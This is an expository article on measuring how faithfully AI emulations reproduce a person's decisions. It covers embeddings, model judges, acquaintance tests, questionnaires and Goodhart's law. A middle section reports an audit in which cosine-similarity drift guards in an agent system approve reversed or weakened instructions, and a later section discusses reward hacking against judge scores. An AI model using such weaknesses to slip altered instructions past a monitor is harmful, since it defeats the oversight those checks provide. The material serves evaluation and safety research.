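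A classifier can also bias the choice of method for building an emulation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which used a decade of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods based on retrieval and memory did better on personal opinions and preferences. A builder who used a style-sensitive classifier to compare them would probably choose fine-tuning, even if the emulation's purpose was to reproduce the person's opinions.

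### Embeddings of topic and embeddings of style

Embedding similarity needs no classifier trained on the original. The embedding model usually gives each text a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the builder compares two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

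The meaning of a high cosine similarity depends on how the embedding model was trained. General-purpose models are mostly meant for search and similar tasks, so they place texts on the same topic close together, even when the texts recommend different things.

Style embeddings are meant to group texts by how they are written. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, used a model trained on sets of three texts. Two were by the same author but from different conversations, and the third was by a different author but from the same conversation as one of the first two. Training moved the embeddings of the first two closer together and the embedding of the third further away. Because the third text shared a topic with one of the others, the model could not succeed by matching topics.

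Abbas tested this model on 600 passages from six genres. For each passage, the task was to pick the human author's real continuation over one by a language model told to match the style. The style embeddings were correct 82% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the alternative, and about as often when a Llama model did.

Accuracy varied widely by genre. The style embeddings were right every time on podcast transcripts but only 55% of the time on academic prose, where guessing gives 50%. That is discouraging for anyone emulating a researcher from published papers. The researcher's emails and forum comments may have a more recognisable style. However, the test involved telling a person from a model, and telling one researcher from another could be easier or harder.

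#### When style is the real target

Some emulations only need the right style, such as one that drafts routine emails for its owner to approve, or a simulated customer used to test a telephone service. For these, simple measures that a person can inspect have advantages over a trained classifier or a style embedding. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) tried two of these measures on simulated customers with eight personas, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer.

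One measure represents each conversation by its runs of two to four characters and compares conversations by cosine similarity. Konnelly and colleagues then computed the AUROC, which here is the chance that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other measure counts features such as hedges, questions, polite phrases and words in capitals, and checks whether personas with a higher specified rate of a feature use it more.

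Specifying how often a persona uses such features, with explicit rules for behaviour, worked better for most models than describing the persona with adjectives. The AUROC rose from 0.449 to 0.636 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.565 to 0.670 for Claude Opus 5, but hardly changed for Gemini models. Feature counts showed that the gains came from acronyms such as "lol" and words in capitals, whose use changed a great deal. Politeness barely changed because assistants are already polite.

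Counts also reveal exaggeration that a classifier output of 0.99 does not. A builder who counts the reviewer's catchphrase will find it in 5% of her memos and 100% of the emulation's, and can correct the overuse.

Konnelly and colleagues warn that a simulated customer can use expressions of politeness or hesitation at the right frequency and still sound wrong. Some met their quotas by repeating "Thank you so much!" and starting sentences with "um". Personas were also easier to tell apart in longer conversations, so a builder should compare texts of similar length. The measures don't assess whether the content of a reply is appropriate, so they are suitable only when someone checks the content separately.

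### Why a reversed decision can look similar

Embeddings often handle negation badly. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase saying that a polar bear study may boost the fight against obesity. One widely used model gave the paraphrase a similarity to the headline of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine models in the example, eight rated the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and one rated them equal.

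The example is worse than average. Across a larger set of sentences, eight general-purpose models chose the paraphrase over the negation 77% of the time. On a harder test that mixed negations with opposites, they averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. Cao then gave more weight to the positions in the vectors that best separated paraphrases from negations. This raised the average on the harder test to 74%, with only 200 training examples from that test. The vectors evidently contain some information about negation, but ordinary cosine similarity gives it little weight.

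The problem extends beyond single sentences and the word "not". *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well embedding models find arguments for or against a given claim. With the strongest model tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. This test is closer to the case of an emulation, because supporters and opponents of a claim write separate texts instead of just editing each other's sentences.

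Fine-tuning the model on opposed arguments cut this error to 2%, but it made the model worse at matching topics. On another set of arguments, the share of results that took the requested side of the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues also tried a standard reranker, a second model that reads the query and each argument together and reorders the results. It lowered the original model's error only to 38.5%, and it raised the fine-tuned model's error to 35.3%.

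This weakness can affect an anchor as well as a score. An emulation that retrieves the original's writings by similarity may get a passage in which she describes a view only to reject it. The passage would be on the right topic and in her voice, so neither topic nor style embeddings would do much to reveal the problem.

### An audit of similarity checks

Some systems use cosine similarity as an automatic safety check, embedding two texts and treating them as equivalent if their similarity is above a fixed cut-off. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) audited several such checks, including a drift guard in a working agent system. When the system rewrote an instruction, the guard tested whether the new version was still the same instruction and raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60.

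Frias gave the guard 56 edits that each broke the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of them. One edit changed "withhold" to "administer" in the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". The two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

The cut-off was so low that the guard passed all 56 broken edits as well as all 15 faithful rewrites. A higher cut-off would not have separated them well, because the broken edits scored from 0.832 to 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites from 0.869 to 0.993. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of broken edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites allowed through, for which guessing gives 0.5. Even the best cut-off, chosen using the test answers, reached only 0.573 on one set of texts and 0.550 on the other.

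The worst results came from small edits with large consequences. When an edit weakened "must" to "should", the AUROC was 0.000 on one set and 0.125 on the other, so the weakened instruction almost always scored as more similar to the source than a faithful rewrite did. Changes to quantities were nearly as bad, at 0.160 and 0.067. Negations, at 0.433 and 0.442, were slightly worse than guessing. For an emulated reviewer, similar changes would be "fund it" becoming "consider funding it", or a recommended budget growing tenfold.

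Frias attributes the failure to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes only a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully in fresh language replaces most of the words. Frias measured shared wording by dividing the number of words two texts had in common by the number of distinct words across the two. The result was about 0.72 for a reversed instruction and its source, and about 0.06 for a full restatement. A score that mainly reflects wording will therefore be higher for the reversal.

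The same regularity can make embeddings look worse than they are. When Frias compared closely worded reversals with loosely worded restatements, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations of embedding set-up and task, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar than every restatement. Frias at first drew a mistaken conclusion from such a comparison, but withdrew it after a review found that the wording was not matched.

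For a fairer test, Frias built pairs in which the wording and the decision varied independently. Across nine embedding set-ups, the AUROC for telling the same decision from the opposite one ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The drift guard's own set-up scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is close to chance. All nine separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 or above.

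The better embedding models did carry information about decisions. When a reversal and a paraphrase were equally close to the source in wording, the two strongest set-ups told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. But this is hard to turn into a working check, because the best cut-off depended heavily on how much wording the two texts shared, and a fixed cut-off can't adjust for that. Across the nine set-ups, two tasks and five cut-offs that Frias found in use, balanced accuracy was never above 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

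#### Repairs that failed

Frias tried the repairs an engineer would probably try first, and tested them on texts from a separate writing session. Replacing the guard's embedding model with a better one gave a balanced accuracy of 0.433, worse than guessing. A second repair, which considered shared wording as well as similarity, reached 0.750 on the guard's first set of texts but only 0.533 on the separately written set, although Frias had predicted that it would pass. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets, so a rule that fitted the first did not fit the second.

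The third repair used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second. The second set had only 30 broken edits and 10 faithful rewrites, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71, and the result is weak evidence against such models in general.

Frias's audit is small. The balanced test had ten pairs for each combination of wording and decision in each task, all labelled by one person. One model generated the texts under one operator, mostly as short software and clinical instructions. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The ranking of embedding models could easily change with other material, but the general weakness is hard to doubt, because Cao and Sparacino and colleagues found it with other texts and models.

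The audit gives anyone building an emulation a strong reason not to use a single similarity cut-off to test whether two answers agree. Checks that measure how far each reply has moved from the start of a session have the same problem, since a reply can reverse a verdict without moving far. When the decision is simple, a builder can have the emulation state it in a fixed form, such as "approve" or "reject", and compare that with the original's recorded choice. Free-form advice is harder to compare. Frias suggests having a judge read both texts together, and relying on it only for the kinds of change that tests have shown it can catch.

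## What model judges, acquaintances and questionnaires measure

A model judge can usually tell "fund it" from "don't fund it", which embedding scores often fail to do. But most judges can't tell whether the person being emulated would have made that decision, because they have nothing to compare it with.

### What a model judge sees

The prompt for a model judge typically contains a description of the person, the conversation so far, one reply and a rating scale. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard version, in which the judge scores the reply from 1 (clearly inconsistent with the profile) to 5 (clearly consistent).

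The fund reviewer's profile might describe her as blunt, fond of cheap experiments and impatient with vague hypotheses. A judge with this profile would flag a long, flattering review as out of character. But it would probably miss an approval she would never have given, because the profile leaves out her rule about experiments whose result would look the same either way. The emulation usually works from the same profile, so it and the judge lack the same information.

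Builders can give a judge more information, such as the original person's past reviews. HumanLM, a method for simulating users, even gives its judge the real person's reply. But judge scores are also common where real decisions are available, as in the study of 217 AI researchers.

### Three consistency scores

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a model judge to measure drift and then to train models against it. Their models played invented people: chat partners with life stories, students with a preferred way of learning, and patients in therapy. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compared two pieces of text and returned J = 1 if they were consistent and J = 0 if not. From these verdicts Abdulhai and colleagues calculated three scores for a conversation in which the character speaks T lines, r₁ to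 r_T:

- Prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ), where P is the character's description and the sum runs over all the lines.
- Line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), where the sum starts at the second line and the minimum is over all earlier lines i.
- Q&A consistency = (1/(TK)) Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), where aₖ is the correct answer to question k of K, and âₜₖ is the character's answer at line t.

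For the prompt-to-line score, the judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation. The score is the share of lines that fit the description. In one conversation, a character from Wisconsin said he came from the Pacific Northwest, and the judge marked the line as a contradiction.

For the line-to-line score, the judge sees the character's earlier lines but not the description. A line scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier line. This score can miss drift entirely. One character from West Virginia copied her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth, Minnesota, then repeated it almost word for word. The repeated lines were wrong for her, but they agreed with each other. In longer conversations, two of the models became less consistent with their descriptions while their line-to-line scores rose, and Abdulhai and colleagues suspect this kind of repetition was the reason.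 An emulated reviewer who became too lenient early in a session and stayed lenient could also score well.

The Q&A score comes closest to testing decisions. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the description, and the character answers them at different points in the conversation. Some are about what the character would do in a particular situation. However, the judge also writes the answer key. A builder with a decision set could keep the procedure but use the original person's recorded choices as the key, so that the score would measure decision agreement during a session.

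#### Agreement with human raters

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 30 people online to rate how consistent the characters' lines were. On average, the judge's verdicts matched the human ratings 80.03% of the time, while the people matched each other 72.91% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.552 between the judge and the people and 0.303 among the people. These figures come from the paper's tables, and those in its text are lower. The judge's agreement with the people varied from 94.32% for line-to-line consistency in open-ended chat to 49.60% for Q&A consistency in the same setting.

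On this evidence, a model judge can replace a hired reader for most of these ratings. But the characters were invented, so the readers knew them only from the same descriptions the judge had. Their agreement with the judge shows that it interprets a description much as people do, but doesn't show whether the description captures a real person's judgment.

Some of the judge's verdicts also look wrong. In one case, it wrote that a student's question suited the student's solitary learning style, but then marked the question as a contradiction. In another, a patient with severe imposter syndrome said that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down, and the judge labeled the statement out of character.

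#### Training on the judge's score

Abdulhai and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They used the prompt-to-line score as the reward.

| Character | Score before training | Score after training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
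| Therapy patient | 0.657 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

Training also raised the judge's scores for long conversations. At 60 lines, the therapy patients' score rose from 0.571 to 0.877. But the same score served as the training reward, and Abdulhai and colleagues report only that human ratings of a small sample changed in the same direction. For the chat partner, ordinary fine-tuning on example dialogues reached 0.980, almost as high as reinforcement learning. The study didn't use any real person's decisions, so it can't show whether training made the characters' choices more or less faithful to anyone.

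Abdulhai and colleagues warn that their method treats identity as fixed and "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". In one of their therapy dialogues, for example, a construction manager named Henry hides his feelings behind jokes. After several patient questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid people will discover that he is not as put together as he pretends. The judge marked this line as inconsistent, although a guarded man might well say it towards the end of a good session.

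The same thing could happen to an emulated researcher. If her profile includes a distrust of small samples, a judge may mark down a review in which the emulation accepts one because the effect is enormous. Training on that judge's score would discourage the emulation from making exceptions, even those the real researcher would make.

### Where judges and readers disagree

Other comparisons of model judges with people give very different results, depending on the task. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's ratings correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, close to the 0.88 correlation between the annotators themselves. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found weaker agreement. Their judge and one human rater gave the same personality rating 62% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 88% of the time. For ratings of how well a model had answered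 questions about its character's experiences and expertise, Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.44.

Choosing between two role-playing performances also seems to be hard for model judges. For *CPO* (2025), five people compared pairs of dialogues. Even on pairs where all five agreed, the best model judge agreed with them only 73.9% of the time, and it did worse on pairs where the people disagreed. *PersonaEval* (2025) tests the more basic skill of identifying which character is speaking in a dialogue from a novel, script or video. The best models got about 69% right, while people got 90.8%. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

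A model judge may also favour text that the same model wrote. Abbas gave a GPT-4o judge the same passages as the style embeddings and asked it to pick the author's real continuation. The judge was right 67.7% of the time when GPT-4o had written the alternative, compared with 84.7% when a Llama model had. This gap may reflect such a bias, or GPT-4o may be the better imitator. Using a judge from a different developer is an easy precaution against the bias.

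The results by genre were more encouraging for anyone emulating a researcher. On academic prose, where the style embeddings were barely better than guessing, the judge correctly told the real text from GPT-4o's continuations 73% of the time. On podcast transcripts it was right only 33% of the time, usually mistaking the model's text for the real speech.

### Near-miss replies

Li and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise a reply that is plausible but slightly out of character. They started with dialogues written to display one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In the easy test, they kept the reply and swapped the profile for its opposite, for example low openness instead of high. The judge had to score the reply higher with the original profile than with the opposite one.

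The hard test used two kinds of near miss. The first replaced the reply with one written for a different trait in the same situation. In one example, a friend congratulates a writer on finishing a book, and the agreeable writer thanks the friend for being selfless and kind. The near miss, written for an extraverted character, also thanks the friend and proposes dinner and drinks. The second kind kept the reply and replaced the profile with one for a different trait, such as high neuroticism instead of high agreeableness.

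Li and colleagues measured strict group accuracy, the share of groups in which the model scored the correct item higher than every wrong one. GPT-5.4 reached 97.0% on the easy test and 44.6% on the hard one. Asking it to consider several aspects of the reply before scoring raised its accuracy on the hard test only to 46.6%.

Part of this fall comes from the test's design. Each easy group has one wrong item and each hard group has two, so random scores would succeed about half the time on the easy test and a third of the time on the hard one. Strict accuracy also counts ties as failures, and ties are common on a 5-point scale. A second measure compares the correct item with each wrong one separately and gives half credit for ties. On that measure, GPT-5.4 fell from 98.5% to 78.9%. Its two scores on the easy test imply that all its failures there were ties.

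Human raters also did worse on the hard test, with strict accuracy falling from 98.0% to 75.0% on a sample of 50 groups from each test. Near misses therefore seem to be a real weakness of model judges, though a smaller one than their drop from 97.0% to 44.6% suggests.

#### Scoring a reply in three parts

Li and colleagues' alternative, PRISM, breaks the rating into three parts:

- task framing, or what the reply is trying to achieve;
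- interpersonal stance, or how it treats the other person;
- linguistic style, or how it is worded.

For each part, a model chooses among three labels. For the stance of a very agreeable character, the labels are roughly "warm and accommodating", "mixed or hard to read" and "blunt". PRISM uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels instead of its final choice. If q is the probability of the label that fits the profile, the score is

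PRISM score = (q_task + q_stance + q_style) / 3

With Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model, PRISM reached 68.2% strict accuracy on the hard test, compared with 36.5% when the same model was asked directly for a rating. But when ties got half credit, PRISM led GPT-5.4 by only 80.85% to 78.90%. PRISM's scores are averages of probabilities, which rarely tie, so much of its advantage in strict accuracy probably comes from its finer scale.

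The method is still useful for diagnosis, because a builder can see whether an emulation's wording has become less accurate while its stance has not. But it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Direct ratings are also less stable than the three-part method. Li and colleagues found that a judge's results could change noticeably when they replaced the 5-point scale with a 7-point one.

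PRISM's labels describe how a person with certain traits tends to behave, but people with the same traits often decide differently. The fund reviewer's profile might call for sceptical framing, a blunt stance and short sentences. "The sample is tiny. Fund it anyway" and "The sample is tiny. Don't fund it" fit all three about equally well. Task framing comes closest to measuring judgment because it could show whether a reply points out flaws, though not whether she would consider this flaw fatal. To score that, a builder would need labels based on her past decisions and would need to check them against decisions the judge had not seen.

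### People who know the original

Friends and colleagues know things about a person that no profile contains. In *IMPersona* (2025), models imitated participants in text conversations with people who knew them. The best system, which combined fine-tuning with a memory of the participant's life, passed as the real person 44.4% of the time.

The judges varied in how well they knew the participants. On a form, each judge rated their closeness to the participant, from stranger to close family, and reported how often the two texted each other and how much the judge used AI assistants. According to Abbas, frequent texting and experience with AI were the two best predictors of whether a judge would detect an imitation. Both help a judge spot unusual messages, but neither has much to do with knowing how the participant makes decisions.

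The conversation topics did not test difficult decisions either. Some were purely stylistic, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Others called for personal knowledge, such as an album that puts the participant in a good mood. A model could get the participant's opinion about hot dogs wrong and still pass if it argued in a familiar way.

Wellyanto and colleagues studied what people notice in such tests, using judges who had known the person for two to 13 years. The researchers identified 12 kinds of evidence, and most groups relied on four: word choice, small habits at the level of individual characters, conscientiousness and extraversion. Judges could spot the AI system because it exaggerated the person's style. Human judges have an advantage here over an in-character classifier, which may reward the same exaggeration. But the system imitated only one person, and the test had so few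 rounds that it could detect only large effects.

#### The Dennett model

An early experiment used experts instead of friends. For a 2023 paper, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, then showed participants his answer to each question alongside four of the model's. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), there were 425 participants, including 25 experts on Dennett's work.

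A random guess would be Dennett's answer 20% of the time, and readers without a background in philosophy did about that well. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), a first-hand account of the experiment, reports that readers of philosophy blogs picked his answer 48% of the time and the experts 51%. The experts did far better than chance but still chose one of the model's answers about half the time.

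GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so a similar test today would probably be harder for the experts. Even if they did no better than chance, that would not show that the model had Dennett's views. Suppose the model answers once that a certain kind of machine could be conscious and another time that it could not. Experts might find both answers plausible as Dennett's, but he can't have agreed with both.

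#### Passing as someone without agreeing with them

The same problem arises with decisions. An emulation could write exactly like the fund reviewer and reject 70% of proposals, as she does, but choose which ones to reject at random and give a believable reason each time. A colleague reading its reviews mixed with hers might find no difference in wording, tone or strictness. Yet the emulation would make the same decision as her only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), while a program that rejected every proposal would agree with her 70% of the time.

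A colleague who knew her thinking well might catch some of the wrong decisions, but a stranger would catch almost none, so the result of such a test depends as much on the judges as on the emulation. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in the Individual Turing Test, imitations that failed with acquaintances did far better with strangers. A claim that people "could not tell the difference" means little unless we know who they were and whether they could have predicted the original's decisions themselves.

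### What an emulation reports about itself

A builder can also give the emulation a personality questionnaire and compare its answers with the original person's. This is quick, and the original may already have taken the questionnaire. The answers show how the emulation describes itself, which is useful only if that description predicts how the emulation behaves.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. In one task, the models chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Another tested whether the models would change their answer to a moral dilemma to agree with a user's conflicting opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

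Only about 24% of the links between a personality trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in studies of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

When Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but hardly acted differently. The researchers calculated how strongly each measure predicted whether a model had received the instruction. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness but 0.03 for giving in to the user's opinion, which should be more common in agreeable people. The second coefficient stayed at 0.32 or below across three wordings of the instruction.

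These tasks may be poor tests of personality. To address this problem in *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried their tasks on people first and kept 11 situations in which people's behaviour corresponded to their questionnaire answers. In each situation, a model gave a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra it would pay for something, and then explained its choice. A GPT-5.4 judge converted the response into a trait score. Its ratings were within one level of the human reference 98.5% of the time, so the judge worked well with a detailed scoring guide and a narrow question.

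Yang and colleagues told 14 models to play people who were high or low on each trait. For 12 of them, behaviour was further from the assigned level than the questionnaire answers were. On a 5-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the assigned level by an average of 0.313 points in its questionnaire answers and 0.537 in its behaviour. Some difference is to be expected, because traits correlated modestly with behaviour in people too, at 0.21 to 0.54.

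A small gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour can also be misleading, because an emulation with no strong opinions could look consistent. Without an assigned persona, a very small Qwen model had a smaller gap than people did (an average squared difference of 0.189 against 0.445) because it stayed near the middle of the scale in both its answers and its behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model state its personality, work out which traits mattered in the situation, and plan a consistent action before deciding. This reduced the average gap by 21.0% across 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, a simple reminder of the persona produced about four-fifths as much improvement. Either prompt may help an emulation act on its description, but neither can correct a description that is wrong about the person being emulated.

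#### When self-reports predict behaviour

Even in people, broad personality traits only weakly predict specific actions, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared a Big Five questionnaire with questions about one particular behaviour. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a specific item would ask whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a given card game. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

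When 11 models answered the specific questions and then did the task in the same conversation, their answers correlated with their behavior on the task at 0.40 on average, excluding the implicit bias test. For the Big Five traits, the highest correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07. On the implicit bias test, models that declared a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

Moving the questions and the task into separate conversations weakened most of these links:

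| Behaviour | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall between their self-reports and their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the models' answers about giving in to others were fairly stable between conversations, but their behaviour was not. Answering the questions first had apparently influenced what the models did next. Assigning a persona generally made the self-reports more stable but did not restore the link to behaviour for any model that had lost it.

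Suppose a builder asks an emulated researcher, "Would you fund an experiment whose result can't distinguish between the hypotheses?" The emulation says no, and a few messages later it correctly rejects such a proposal. The question may have caused the correct decision, and the emulation might approve the same proposal in a fresh session. Such questions therefore belong in a separate session from the decisions they are meant to predict.

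The original's own answers have a similar weakness. People's intentions correlate with their actions at 0.47, which leaves plenty of room for error. A reviewer who says she always rejects such experiments may have funded several, so her recorded decisions are a better guide than her answers.

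## Why tuning on a score can worsen the decisions

By Goodhart's law, a consistency score becomes less reliable once a builder tunes on it. The harm depends on what the tuning changes.

Call a setting's average consistency score S and its decision agreement D. Because D requires the original's recorded choices, most tuning goes on without it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of a response's true quality, the judge's biases and noise. For the emulated fund reviewer, true quality would be how closely the emulation's decisions match hers, and the biases would include a preference for her catchphrases. Tuning then tends to go as follows:

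1. The builder changes something, such as the number of writing samples in the prompt, and S rises.
2. The rise may come from better decisions, a closer voice or luck, and S doesn't show which.
3. The builder keeps the change and starts the next round from there.
4. Because voice is easier to copy than judgment, most of the gain in S after several rounds comes from voice.
5. If voice and judgment compete for something limited, such as space in the prompt, D falls while S keeps rising.

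Without that competition, tuning on S mostly wastes effort. With it, tuning can leave the emulation worse than it was at the start.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal. Here the proxy is S and the goal is D.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random error. The settings with the highest S tend to be those whose scores were raised most by error, so their D is lower than S suggests. If a builder tests 50 settings of the emulated reviewer on ten questions each, the highest-scoring one is probably a fairly good setting that also happened to produce more typical replies than it usually would. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this.

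Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy worked. Ordinary prompts that contain more of the reviewer's phrases may also contain more of her thinking, but this no longer holds when a prompt contains almost nothing except her phrases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a sign of the goal that doesn't cause the goal. Suppose the reviewer tends to open a memo with a question when she has found a proposal's weak point. Telling the emulation to open every memo with a question doesn't make it scrutinize proposals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

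Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. If a company that sells emulations knows which classifier its customer will use to check them, it can tune them against that classifier before delivery. Paying a contractor for each point of S would have a similar effect. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on cobras led people to breed them.

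### Picking the best of many settings

For regressional Goodhart, a short formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose that across the settings a builder might try, S and D are jointly normal with correlation r. A setting whose S is z standard deviations above average then has an expected D that is r × z standard deviations above average. If the builder tries n settings and keeps the one with the highest S, the average value of z for the winner is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. So

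expected gain in D = r × (standard deviation of D) × (expected maximum of n standard normals)

The table assumes that D has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across settings.

| Settings tried (n) | Expected maximum | Gain in D if r = 0.3 | Gain in D if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points | 12.5 points |
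| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.9 points | 16.2 points |

With r = 0.3, a builder who tries 100 settings gains 3.8 points on average, compared with 12.5 if r were 1. Trying 1,000 settings instead of 100 raises the 3.8-point gain by about one point.

As long as r is positive and the normal model holds, picking by S therefore helps on average, though a weaker correlation makes the gain smaller. With r = 0.3 and n = 100, the winning setting still has a D below the average of all the settings about one time in five. If r is negative, picking by S does harm on average, and the harm grows with the number of settings the builder tries.

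The formula also implies that a score captures a share r of the gain from a perfect score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides a check on this. Five model judges each picked the best of four chatbot replies to each of about 500 prompts, and their picks were compared with reference scores. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference and captured 69.4% of the possible gain over a random pick. The worst, Llama-3.3-70B, had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 18.6%. The other three were within six percentage points of the formula's prediction, although real scores are not exactly normally distributed.

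Those correlations are calculated across replies to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, with 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 as the judge, the correlation was 0.47 over all replies but only 0.27 within prompts, and the judge captured 21.0% of the possible gain. The overall correlation was higher because the judge and the reference agreed about which prompts got good replies from every model, which doesn't help anyone choose between replies to the same prompt. A builder who correlates scores with correct decisions over all of an emulation's replies could also get a misleadingly high r, because some questions are easy to answer both correctly and in character under any setting. The r relevant to tuning comes from comparing settings on the same questions.

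Part of the loss came from rounding. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two replies directly, the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, comparing every pair did worse than ordinary scoring in a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for how much judging each method required.

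### How agreement can fall below where it started

Ordinary noise can't explain a fall in D, because if S is D plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher S always means a higher expected D. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. If the gap is long-tailed, extreme scores can come mostly from the gap. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. That assumption would be doubtful for an emulation, because material that improves the voice may replace material that improves the decisions.

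An invented example shows how this could happen. The builder of the emulated reviewer has a fixed amount of space in the prompt. A share x of it holds excerpts chosen for their style, and the rest holds records of her past decisions. Suppose that

S = 0.50 + 0.45x

D = 0.62 + 0.20x − 0.30x²

The first few excerpts help D because they show how she weighs one consideration against another. Later excerpts add little more about this, and each one takes the place of a decision record that the emulation could have used.

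| Share of style excerpts (x) | Score (S) | Decision agreement (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.637 |
| 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.648 |
| 0.3 | 0.635 | 0.653 |
| 1/3 | 0.650 | 0.653 |
| 2/3 | 0.800 | 0.620 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.520 |

D changes at the rate 0.20 − 0.60x, so it rises until x = 1/3 and falls after that. At x = 2/3, the emulation agrees with the reviewer only as often as it did with no excerpts. At x = 1, the score has nearly doubled, to 0.95, but agreement is 0.52, ten points below where it started.

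Suppose the builder first runs a pilot, measuring S and D at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. D rises at every step, and its correlation with S is 0.97. A straight line fitted to the four points predicts a D of about 0.73 at x = 1. The builder would approve the score and tune on it, but the correlation is −0.77 when S and D are measured from x = 0 to x = 1 in steps of 0.1.

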